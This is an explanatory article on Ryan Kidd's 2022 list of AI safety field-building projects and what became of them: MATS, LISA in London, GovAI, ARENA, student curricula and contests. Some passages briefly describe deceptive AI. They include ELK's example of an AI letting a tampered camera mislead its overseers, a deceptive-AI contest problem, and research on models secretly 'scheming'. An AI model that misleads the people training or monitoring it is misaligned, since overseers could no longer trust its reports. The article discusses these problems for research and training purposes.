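# Ryan Kidd's "Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem" (2022) and what was built from it

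## What did Kidd propose in 2022, and why?

AI safety is a research field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its technical work is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Field-building is work that adds people, organizations and infrastructure to the field. "Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem" is a short field-building post by Ryan Kidd, who co-led the research training program MATS. Kidd published it on 5 December 2022 (UTC) on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It lists thirteen projects that Kidd thought someone might usefully start: training programs, workshops, courses, contests, an office and recruiting organizations.

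Kidd wrote the post because people at EAGxBerkeley 2022, a regional effective altruism conference, had asked him several times what new projects might help AI safety and "longtermist" research, which is research meant to improve the far future. The post drew no comments on the EA Forum, and the discussion took place on LessWrong, a related forum where Kidd also posted it.

### Kidd and MATS in 2022

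Kidd had done a physics PhD in Australia and run his university's effective altruism group for three or four years. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he first came to MATS as one of five participants in its pilot, which MATS dates to the winter of 2021–22. During the pilot he went to Berkeley, met the organizers and gave them recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. The original organizers then left one after another, and Christian Smith joined Kidd as co-director.

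MATS stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and people usually wrote "SERI MATS" because the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it with partners. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) announced a summer program in three stages. Fellows, then called scholars, first read about one research agenda online for four weeks, at roughly ten hours a week. They then spent two weeks on a trial project with a mentor, an established researcher. If that went well, they came to Berkeley for eight weeks of research. The stipend was $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the third.

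MATS was growing fast. The April announcement had six mentors, and by October SERI listed seventeen, each of whom would meet fellows for an hour or two a week. Kidd put the winter cohort at 55 in-person fellows. When he wrote the list, the program was less than a year old, and he described it as still in its "beta versions".

### The thirteen projects

Kidd hedged the list heavily. He called the projects "probably" good, said he "might be excited" to see them, listed them in no particular order, and invited criticism. Before the list, he wrote that existing projects could "urgently absorb strong management and operations talent", and gave as examples MATS, the Center for AI Safety and REMIX, an interpretability research program at the nonprofit lab Redwood Research. A capable manager who read the post had at least as good a case for joining one of those as for starting a new project.

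In his order, the projects were:

1. A London copy of MATS, with mentors from nearby groups such as DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Conjecture, an alignment startup.
2. A mentorship program with rolling admissions, for mentors and fellows whom fixed cohorts do not suit.
3. A counterpart to MATS for AI governance, the study of how institutions and laws should handle AI.
4. A "bi-yearly" workshop for leaders of university AI safety groups, on spotting talent and fostering student research.
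5. An organization to supplement the worldview investigations team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.
6. More programs like ARENA, a course that trains machine-learning engineers for safety work.
7. More contests like ELK, the Alignment Research Center's prize contest on getting an AI system to report what it knows.
8. More ready-made curricula for university groups, like AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course from the group EA Cambridge.
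9. A template for a university course on "precipism", after *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.
10. Hackathons in which people with strong machine-learning knowledge write good-faith critiques of alignment papers.
11. A New York hub to find people and handle logistics for a safety group that Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, was planning.
12. More organizations like the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, to draw established machine-learning researchers into alignment.
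13. An organization to recruit cybersecurity specialists, modeled on the Legal Priorities Project, which recruited lawyers for longtermist research.

Kidd specified some proposals in much more detail than others. He described the Open Philanthropy item only by analogy, saying the new organization should supplement that team's work as the Global Challenges Project had supplemented the Centre for Effective Altruism's workshops and the advising calls of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. For the contest, he said organizers should spell out what counts as a move by the "builder", who proposes a solution, and by the "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails. They should also define success, decide whom they want to attract and know where the winners will go afterwards. He supplied three starting problems, all from the questions that MATS mentors used to select applicants.

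Kidd's list has no item for an incubator, a program that helps founders start new organizations, although he later made founders a priority. Akash's *AI Safety field-building projects I’d like to see*, a similar list of eleven projects from 2022, did include "Active Grantmaking + Project Incubation". Kidd also didn't propose research management as such, meaning staff who work alongside the mentor to help fellows plan, carry out and finish their research, but he was building something close to it in his own program, MATS. In that same winter's cohort, MATS introduced "Scholar Support" staff to give fellows one-to-one help with planning and getting unstuck, and after the summer of 2023 it widened their job to include research management. In 2022, Kidd seems to have seen this as a feature of MATS rather than a project for somebody else.

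### Why these projects

Much of the list follows from a shortage of mentor time. In its April announcement, SERI called mentor time the program's "limiting constraint" and said MATS would therefore rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. SERI also held that many potential alignment researchers had the ability but lacked contacts, peers, money or a tolerance for risk. A program could supply most of these more easily than it could supply good mentors.

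If mentors are the constraint, a second MATS might only divide the same few people. A commenter on Akash's list reported hearing this from a MATS organizer, who thought that only about fifteen people could do this kind of mentoring, so only one program would survive if a rival opened at MIT. Akash doubted this, since researchers with moderate experience could take on mentees, much as graduate students supervise undergraduates, and other styles of training need fewer mentors per trainee. MATS had seventeen mentors that October, which suggests that the pool was less fixed than the organizer thought. Kidd's proposals fall between these positions. He wanted new programs chiefly where they would reach mentors whom MATS could not: those who lived near London, worked on governance, or wanted help in months when no cohort was running. He thought a London version of MATS should wait until the original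 had fixed its early problems and outgrown a single city, perhaps by the winter of 2023, and that its founders should talk to the MATS team first.

In the comments, Kidd gave a further reason for prioritizing mentorship over plain skills training. He distinguished "research leads", who can set a direction for others, from "research supporters", who carry out the work. He argued that the field can train or hire supporters fairly easily, but that each new lead raises its "carrying capacity", the number of people it can put to good use. MATS therefore tried to develop leads faster. This reasoning implies that more engineering courses should be a low priority, which Kidd more or less conceded. He recommended them only because hundreds of people seemed to be finishing AGI Safety Fundamentals wanting to build their skills, with almost nowhere to go next.

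That worry about what comes next recurs across the items. Kidd used the phrase "user journey" for both the group leaders' workshop and the contests. Together, the projects form a rough path in which a student meets the subject in a university group, works through a ready-made curriculum, learns engineering in a course like ARENA, and does research under a mentor. When a commenter suggested another addition to the list, Kidd answered that graduates of the introductory course needed longer programs and low-stakes jobs where they could become good at research, management or operations, rather than "another short workshop" or brief calls with busy researchers.

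He also wanted the field to spread out geographically and to specialize. One commenter doubted that governance needed its own program, since MATS could add governance mentors. Kidd replied that people grow more as researchers in a cohort with one dominant focus, that political scientists need different advertising and seminars, and that governance mentors might displace good alignment mentors from a program that was already large. He added that he knew the governance literature less well and that the Bay Area was not the center of American governance. The commenter disputed the last point, arguing that OpenAI, Google and Meta are in the Bay Area and that their decisions may matter more than Washington's. This is a fair objection about geography, but it does not address Kidd's arguments about focus and crowding.

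### Vetting

The most serious doubt about the list was that people would take the training and use it for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer and requires much the same engineering skills as safety work. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered people interested in alignment training in modern machine-learning engineering, a skill AI companies also look for in new hires. Kidd named this bootcamp as one model for the engineering item on his list, but in the comments he said he was "scared" of bootcamps that act as feeders for capabilities organizations. For the item on recruiting established researchers, he called in the post for strong vetting of proposals, possibly by "extremely skeptical and doomy" alignment researchers.

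An organizer from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which was about to run its own winter bootcamp, expected bad-faith applicants and planned to filter them out by asking for references and for completion of AGI Safety Fundamentals. But the organizer recognized that people will feign interest in alignment once word spreads that it earns them free training.

Kidd's case for screening rested partly on cost. Training takes up the time of researchers and support staff. Money had also become tighter: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had financed a large longtermist fund, had collapsed a month earlier, and Kidd estimated that longtermist funding was about 30% depleted. He suggested several remedies:

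- make the introductory course a condition of entry to any bootcamp;
- choose people who already have machine-learning skills and put them into research programs, instead of teaching the skills from scratch;
- interview applicants about their motives;
- steer projects toward academic mentors and funding from outside the longtermist world;
- pay about 30% less than a technology internship, so that people who plan to leave for capabilities work go elsewhere.

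The pay cut is hard to reconcile with MATS's own theory. SERI had named financial insecurity and low risk tolerance among the ordinary barriers that kept able people out, and lower pay raises both barriers for applicants without savings, even sincere ones.

In 2023, MATS published a post defending its approach to growth. One commenter argued that a safety program could hardly be what drew someone into the AI industry, since everyone already knew AI was the place to go for money or status. MATS agreed that it added little to the general excitement about AI, but it kept screening applicants. Someone who came only for access to mentors at the leading AI companies might speed up capabilities work, and would take a place from someone who cared about the risk. Still, MATS did not think the harm per person was large, and judged one additional typical fellow working on safety to be worth five to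 ten additional typical capabilities researchers.

A 2024 survey by MATS of alumni from its first four programs provides a little evidence of how well the screening worked. Of the 72 people who replied, one (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left safety work probably had less reason to. MATS is also a selective research program, so the result is weak evidence about bootcamps that teach engineering to larger numbers of people.

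### China and the test of commitment

Another commenter asked about a hub for conceptual AI safety research in China. A technology recession and American restrictions on chip exports had left many talented researchers there looking for work, and the commenter knew of no safety team in the Chinese-speaking world at the level of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group in Berkeley. Kidd was interested, partly because US visa rules made it hard for MATS to bring in Chinese fellows, but he wanted any such program to "select hard for value alignment".

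The commenter asked what that could mean in a country where hardly anyone had heard of effective altruism, and thought close conformity with the movement's culture was unlikely. Practical obstacles included legal limits on sharing some data abroad and the difficulty of keeping research private. Kidd answered that his test was whether a person wanted to improve humanity's long-term future by reducing existential risk, not whether they showed cultural markers or identified as an effective altruist. He thought it did more harm than good to train people who would happily take capabilities jobs and would not push their employers toward safety.

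That clarifies the definition, but the difficulty remains because the test still asks for an altruistic motive. A later LessWrong post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, says many Chinese people regard the wish to change the world as naive and impractical, and concludes that an altruistic approach to alignment is bound to fail there. It points instead to laid-off researchers who are eager to get into the next big thing early. Kidd's test would turn away people much like them. The post reports one person's impressions, but if they are roughly right, a Chinese program that used Kidd's test would have to reject most of its applicants.

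A commenter wondered whether one organization could handle visas for the whole field. Kidd thought fiscal sponsors, charities that let small projects operate under their legal status, could do this, and that there might be room for more of them.

### An annual conference

One reader called the proposals "robustly good" and suggested adding a yearly conference on existential safety. Kidd named two events that partly filled this gap, the AI Safety Unconference and the Stanford Existential Risks Conference, but he thought neither prioritized safety researchers. The unconference might be aimed at outsiders visiting for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the Stanford event also covered other existential risks. He wrote that a separate conference could be valuable, as could a stronger safety presence at NeurIPS, though he had not thought deeply about that.

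A member of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism later explored supporting a global safety conference in 2024, probably without the Centre's name on it. In the discussion that followed, one researcher hoped for a yearly meeting where every major group would present its latest results, so that people in the field would at least know what the others were doing. That effort had ended by June 2026, when Chen (2026) still called for a "legit, academic AI safety conference" in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*.

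## Were the training programs and offices built?

By late 2026, London had a shared AI safety office and several mentored research programs, but nobody had built the New York hub. Governance researchers could apply for fellowships in London and Washington, and ARENA had run its engineering course eight times. MATS had also launched a program with rolling start dates, though it serves different people than Kidd had in mind in 2022.

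### London

Kidd acted on the London item himself by founding the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) with Christian Smith, his co-director at MATS, and several others. LISA opened in September 2023, nine months after the list. It is a shared office for small organizations, training programs and independent researchers. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who ran LISA, listed among its early tenants Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses. Long-term residents pay desk rates that depend on their circumstances, and a few short-term visitors work there for free.

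The founders argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had many researchers and engineers who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. British immigration rules made it easier to bring in a cohort of fellows than American rules did, and government officials worked nearby.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for LISA's general support, one of $237,000 and one of £563,600. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* describes a further grant of £640,000 over two years for the office. The three grants total about $1.8 million. LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, with the purposes of advancing education in AI safety and protecting the public, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. Kidd was still one of its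 six trustees in 2026, according to the commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page.

MATS first came to London as one of the organisations hosted by LISA. Initially, it sent only fellows on its extension, the months of further research after the main program. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, said that one early extension "would not have been possible without LISA", because MATS had only one team member in the city. The next extension, from April to July 2024, had 36 fellows in London, Berkeley and elsewhere, and two full-time research management positions in London. MATS later took its own London office near Old Street. In the summer of 2026, most fellows still worked in Berkeley. According to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, London was for some fellows with British mentors, and a fallback for anyone who could not get an American visa.

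Other groups also run programs at LISA. Pivotal offers a nine-week, full-time fellowship with mentors from organizations such as Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Fellows receive £6,000 to £8,000 plus help with housing and travel, and most write a research paper or report. About 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. LASR Labs runs a 13-week program and was paying £11,000 for it, according to a commenter quoted in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong.

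LISA rents desks to researchers instead of matching fellows with mentors, so it is not a "MATS clone". Pivotal is much closer to one, and MATS has its own London branch. Together, they use mentors who live nearby and have given the city a research community, which is most of what Kidd wanted from a London program. They also arrived close to the date he suggested, the winter of 2023. He also hoped that each region would specialize, but there is less sign of that. Pivotal's projects cover technical safety, governance and biosecurity, much the same range as MATS, and MATS places its fellows according to where their mentors prefer to work.

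### How a MATS fellowship works

The Winter 2027 program differs considerably from the three-stage program of 2022. Applicants had until 6 September 2026 to submit a general application for one or more research tracks. Admission has several stages, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page explains that some tracks and mentors set further evaluations after the general application. Successful applicants work with their mentors for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley or London.

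During those weeks MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Each fellow also gets a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 in the others, which pays for the processors and AI models their experiments require.

Kidd wrote that MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before the summer of 2023 to support more fellows, and then to $30 before the following winter, after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would have accepted that rate. The autumn 2026 cohort, MATS's first in that season, received $5,000 a month, or about $29 an hour for a 40-hour week. The new rate works out to about $37 an hour.

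A fellow and a mentor meet for 30 minutes a week by default. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a former London staff member, they discuss only what the fellow has done and what to try next. A research manager handles everything else. The fellow also writes a research plan and presents results at a symposium.

Fellows can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, with continued mentorship and compute and a stipend of $7,680 a month. More than 80% of those who apply get one. For many people, the 12 weeks are the start of a research job that lasts nine months or more. The program announced in 2022 was eight weeks in Berkeley.

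### What research managers do

*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked for MATS in London in 2025, describes a typical week. The manager meets one-on-one with each fellow for about 30 minutes. They discuss progress and well-being, look for weaknesses in the planned experiments, set goals for the next week, and decide what the fellow most needs to ask the mentor. The manager spends roughly another hour per fellow on follow-up work, such as commenting on a draft, reviewing a job or grant application, or fixing a problem with computing accounts.

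The manager also helps mentors, whose time has always been the program's scarcest resource. The manager can summarize meetings, help fellows prepare demonstrations and track deadlines, which leaves the mentor's half hour free for research.

Managers don't always need to understand the research in depth. The same author found that asking about priorities or collaborators could help a fellow even when they discussed the project only in the abstract. Pushing back was a harder part of the job. A manager who is supportive but not critical enough early in a project can let a fellow run uninformative experiments. The relationship also varies considerably, and with some fellows it is little more than a weekly progress check.

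Research management has become a substantial profession at MATS, whose staff page lists more than 25 research managers, including former software engineers, an actuary and a diplomat. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and requires two to five years' experience in some mix of managing projects or people, research, policy and mentoring. A PhD is optional. According to *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders*, 80,000 Hours has named a shortage of research managers as a bottleneck in AI safety.

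Independent researchers usually have nobody in this role. Companies give their researchers managers and universities give their doctoral students supervisors, but a personal grant normally pays for one person to work alone. Fox and colleagues held that people who work alone are less productive, partly because they lack colleagues who will challenge their ideas. They also spend time on chores that an employer would handle, such as setting up a legal entity to receive a grant, and have no one nearby to help install a software package or quickly find the flaw in an idea. An office like LISA can provide nearby colleagues and some administrative help, but it does not by itself provide someone whose job is to ask every week whether the project is still worth doing.

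The evidence that research managers improve research comes mostly from people who have done the job or employ others to do it. The claim is plausible, but MATS fellows also get money, mentors and peers, so it would be hard to tell how much of their output is due to the managers.

### Rolling admissions

Kidd's main example of someone who needed rolling admissions was an established researcher who might suddenly want to train or use a junior colleague at any time of year and had no staff to arrange it. In a follow-up comment, he said he imagined something like AI Safety Camp, an existing program of team projects, "except with the capacity to offer visas".

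Kidd later pointed to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which began after his list, but said he did not think it could offer visas. SPAR pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects, part-time and online. It asks mentors for two to ten hours a week. It has grown large, with more than 130 projects in the spring of 2026. Mentors review applications as they come in, but SPAR scheduled the projects for fixed dates, from 16 February to 16 May. Remote mentees don't need visas, so the lack of them matters mainly to mentors who want someone full-time in the same office.

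In August 2026 MATS announced the MATS Residency, a program that does have rolling start dates. It will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months each. It has three application windows a year, and the first closed on 31 October 2026. MATS planned to make final offers in late December and have the first residents start in early 2027.

The residency offers terms similar to those of a senior job. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, compute with no preset limit, visa support and up to $25,000 for relocation. Residents can use MATS offices in London, Berkeley or Washington and must spend at least a third of their time in one of them.

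Each resident follows an individual timeline. As MATS's *How it works* explains, the work proceeds in blocks, typically of 12 weeks. At the end of a block the resident submits the work done, the evidence it produced and the aims of the next block, and a panel of MATS staff and outside advisors reviews the package. The advisors do not supervise from day to day. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks:

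- Bridge is for experienced people who want to move into AI safety, such as professors, diplomats, security specialists and researchers who have been making AI more capable. It lasts 6 to 24 months and includes help with finding a job afterwards.
- Anchor is for independent safety researchers who want to pursue their own agenda for one to two years without becoming managers. They have a major review after 12 months.
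- Incubation is for people who are starting a new research agenda, and possibly an organization to pursue it. It lasts 6 to 24 months. Applicants must submit a 90-day plan that states what evidence would make them stop or change course, along with a plan for governance and publication.

The Residency solves the visa problem and lets people begin at different times. But it reverses part of the 2022 idea by supporting researchers who direct their own work and doing little for a mentor who needs an assistant. Someone like the researcher in Kidd's example could become a resident but would still have to find the junior colleague elsewhere.

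Mentors now have a shorter wait for a cohort because MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, starting roughly four months apart. This may be enough for most mentors, but there still seems to be no program that will find a mentor a full-time fellow in any month, with a visa if necessary.

### Governance

Kidd's third item was a governance counterpart to MATS. He wrote that the summer and winter fellowships at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) were "addressing this niche". GovAI, a research organization several years older than the list, was already taking fellows in 2022, so the program he proposed largely existed. GovAI's program has since grown a great deal.

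The fellowships last three months. Each fellow carries out a supervised research project of their choice, attends seminars and question sessions with experts, and gets to know people in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows in 2025, more than double the year before, although its director's introduction gives the number as 74. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000 over the same period, or more than 200 for every place. About 60% of alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowships ended. GovAI expected to host around 100 fellows in 2026.

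On LessWrong in 2022, one commenter argued that the best training organization for governance research would be "substantially different" from MATS, and Kidd doubted that the Bay Area was the right place for it. GovAI's format is fairly similar to MATS's, with a supervised project and a seminar series over a few months. Kidd's doubt about the location has held up better. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and opened its first American fellowship in Washington that October, close to the officials its fellows hope to advise or join. For the summer of 2026, it also planned a track for people who work in communications, operations or fundraising, whereas MATS was designed as a research apprenticeship.

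MATS has added governance to its own program, which Kidd argued against in 2022. For Winter 2027, it has a policy and governance track and is looking for policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as national security and US-China relations. Kidd's fear that governance would crowd out alignment mentors was reasonable when the program had 17 mentors, but MATS planned for 100 in the summer of 2026. MATS has also hired governance specialists as research managers, including a former US diplomat and the former head of a group that lobbied Congress on AI safety. It also has an office in Washington.

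### Engineering courses

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, also predates the list. Kidd asked for "further programs" like it to train engineers "at scale". ARENA now holds its courses at LISA, and Open Philanthropy gave it £817,200 through the grant *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025*.

The eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. On a typical day, participants heard a lecture in the morning and then worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. The five weeks went as follows:

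1. An optional week on the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the standard software for building them.
2. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. Participants built a transformer from scratch.
3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, including the use of human feedback to train language models.
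4. Evaluations, in which participants designed tests for dangerous abilities or poor alignment in language models and built AI agents to run them on.
5. A project of the participant's own, combined with career talks and conversations with alumni.

ARENA judges each course by whether it attracted strong participants, taught them the skills, connected them with other people in AI safety and sped up their move into the field. The eighth course received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of those had doctorates or were working toward them, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. When choosing participants, ARENA considered whether they were likely to work on safety rather than on AI development in general, as Kidd had wanted bootcamps to do.

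Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after. The averages rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, nearly twice as long as in the course. The saving was largest for reinforcement learning and small for evaluations, where one week in class replaced an estimated 1.3 weeks of private study. These are self-assessments by people who had just enjoyed a course, so they are better evidence of confidence than of ability. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than speed.

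Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. Most of the others were applying or planned to apply. Five weeks is too short to expect many new jobs, and later surveys would give a fairer picture.

ARENA has done less to increase the number of training places. By its own count, its seventh course, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants from about 370 applications. Applications then rose by half, while the class shrank to 26. A class of that size can take only a few of the hundreds of introductory-course graduates for whom Kidd had wanted more places. ARENA says it is not an entry-level program, and it hopes to expand. Space may be one obstacle. Participants rated the LISA office's value to them at 9.4 out of 10,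 but four complained that it had become too crowded to concentrate in.

### New York

The hub was meant to support Sam Bowman's group at New York University, but Bowman commented on the LessWrong post that his lab was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support for now". Kidd later wrote that, because of this comment, he no longer thought the hub was worthwhile.

Bowman had added that more could probably be done to build and coordinate alignment research in New York generally. Kidd did not take up this idea, which was closer to LISA than to a support office for one professor. When MATS added offices outside Berkeley, it chose London and Washington.

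## What became of the courses, contests and recruiting projects?

By late 2026, leaders of student AI safety groups had workshops and a choice of free curricula, and experienced security engineers had several new ways into the field. Organizers had also run many contests and hackathons, but these mostly rewarded experiments and software rather than the written arguments Kidd had mainly wanted. Nobody seems to have produced a widely used course on "precipism".

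### Workshops for student groups

Kidd wanted the workshop for university group leaders to cover talent-spotting, student research and "alignment macrostrategy", meaning how the different efforts to make AI safe fit together and the role of student groups in them. He later commented that several workshops had run but "none quite fits my vision". He seems to have written this by late 2024, so he may not have had the most recent workshops in mind.

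The closest match is now OASIS, a workshop for student organizers that Kairos runs. Kairos is a nonprofit that started in mid-2024 and also runs SPAR. Kidd was one of 15 speakers at OASIS in August 2025, according to CAIAC's *News* (2025), from a student group at Columbia University.

At an earlier workshop, OASIS 3.0, about 15 student organizers voted on claims about how to run a group, and *AI Safety University Organizing* reports the results. Many of the claims were practical. For example, nine organizers agreed and two disagreed that students should do the reading during the session, since many don't do it at home. Other votes bear directly on what Kidd wanted the workshop to teach. Three organizers thought groups should select for talent over motivation and nine disagreed, though everyone wanted to discuss the question further. Seven thought research projects were a good next step after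 an introductory course, and five did not. Groups that had tried running their own projects had mixed success at best, and the organizers generally preferred to send members to programs like SPAR and MATS. This weakens the case for training student leaders to supervise research, at least where a group has no experienced mentors nearby.

Student groups now get more continuous support than an occasional workshop could provide. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's funding for student organizers and combined it with mentorship in a single program. Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Kairos plans to fund regional organizers who each help several groups, and residences where organizers can learn from one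 another.

Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With funding from Kairos, they are looking for students who could start new ones. They cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. Kidd has rejected the claim that effective altruism student clubs were the main source of people entering alignment, "at least from the MATS perspective". The survey and Kidd may both be right, since the typical MATS fellow in the summer of 2024 was 27 and student groups also supply people to policy and other work.

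### Curricula and the precipism course

Student groups no longer lack ready-made curricula. BlueDot Impact offers four courses, on technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and strategy for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). According to BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026), anyone may adapt the material without asking if they credit BlueDot and market the course under a different name. BlueDot also shares discussion documents, a training course for facilitators and most of its software. Promising groups can apply for money for a venue, snacks or stipends. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

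AI Safety Collab (2025) took over more of the work by giving local groups templates, facilitator training and coordination calls for an eight-week course, with an optional four-week project afterwards. In its earlier rounds, 63% of participants finished. Some groups write their own material instead. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group that assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, much as the organizers at OASIS 3.0 recommended.

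The precipism course would have covered more than AI. Kidd wanted students to "critically analyze" *The Precipice* alongside William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Holden Karnofsky's "The Most Important Century", reports from Open Philanthropy and ethics papers from the Global Priorities Institute. The subject is now taught in other formats. The Global Challenges Project (GCP), which Kairos has taken over, runs three-day workshops where participants think critically about AI safety and biosecurity, according to Topaz, writing for Kairos. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* as an educational resource. Neither gives professors a template for a semester-long course on whether the longtermist arguments are sound.

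### AI safety as an academic subject

Universities have been more willing to teach AI safety itself. The course directory *Self study* lists a Stanford course on the technical challenges of building reliable, ethical and aligned systems. The Stanford Center for AI Safety holds an annual meeting, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016, invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

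The field's conferences are still small. TAIS, the Technical AI Safety Conference, met in Oxford for one day in May 2026. It had room for 300 people, and MATS sponsored it. The Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop that September was a one-day, invitation-only event for faculty, doctoral students and others from universities such as Harvard and MIT. The field's journals are even weaker, and in 2026 people were still proposing a good AI safety journal as a new project.

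This distance from universities may make the research less rigorous. According to Transformer, researchers left universities partly because they could not get enough computing power or access to the best models. They then stopped waiting for peer review, which takes about three months even at the fastest conferences, and posted papers on preprint servers or LessWrong. Many also live, work and socialize with one another and with their funders. A weak idea can therefore spread widely before a skeptical outsider looks at it.

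Transformer gives two main examples. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and "reinvent" existing methods. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the failed research on ape language 50 years ago. They think researchers who already fear rogue AI tend to read too much into a model's behavior, and note that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers.

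Formal peer review might not fix this. Machine-learning reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them hand papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning also rely on preprints. Transformer has examples and interviews, but no comparison of error rates inside and outside universities. The criticism is more convincing about who reads the work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for not publishing in machine-learning venues. They already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is a problem because researchers who talk only to people they already work with can miss objections from everyone else.

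### The ELK prize and later contests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based its ELK prize on a problem that entrants could work on with pen and paper. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people monitor through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture can look fine after the diamond is gone. The AI may know the diamond is gone, and the problem is to train it to say so rather than what a person watching the screen would believe. The two kinds of answer are hard to distinguish by testing. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* points out that successful deception looks like truth-telling to the people giving the rewards.

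Work on the problem proceeds as a game with two roles, and one person can play both:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the AI that should make it report what it knows.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the training would instead produce an AI that tells people what they expect to hear.
3. The builder changes the proposal to handle that situation, and the breaker looks for another.

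The breaker only has to show that a failure could happen, even if it is unlikely. This makes the game demanding, possibly too demanding. One commenter in a discussion with Kidd thought the worst-case problem might have no solution, but that a method that works on most real neural networks could be good enough.

One reader's experience of ELK shows why Kidd wanted organizers to spell out these steps and what counts as success. The reader, a machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience, came up with two strategies in two hours and could not find a counterexample to either. They seemed suspiciously easy, so the reader assumed they rested on a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Clearer rules might have helped the reader check that assumption.

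The ELK contest gave winners a possible next step, since its main purpose was to find people ARC might hire. It contributed less to solving the problem itself. A LessWrong post about a year later estimated that hundreds of hours and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into the contest, and its author knew of no entry that the judges had found both very promising and new.

Kidd's three suggestions for new contests were similarly theoretical:

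- Evan Hubinger's deceptive AI problem, about systems that mislead the people training them.
- Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares's diamond maximizer problem, about how to get an AI that really wants to make diamonds.
- Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's training stories problem, about explaining how a training process would lead to the AI its designers intend.

Organizers mostly ran empirical events instead. Kidd later saw "a profusion of empirical ML hackathons and contests", and described the hackathons that the nonprofit Apart Research runs as largely empirical, though still valuable. A recent example is Apart's Global South hackathon in June 2026. The listing site Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker describes a three-day event on tools, evaluations and policy research, with a route to fellowships and jobs, the next step Kidd had asked for. ARC has run another contest, the White-Box Estimation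 Challenge, which AI Safety Events and Training (2026) lists as running from June to September on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

Empirical contests are probably more common because they are easier to judge. An organizer can run a program and score the result, whereas a theoretical argument needs an expert to read it and look for flaws. Kidd still thinks "theoretical builder-breaker" is an important skill that more people should learn.

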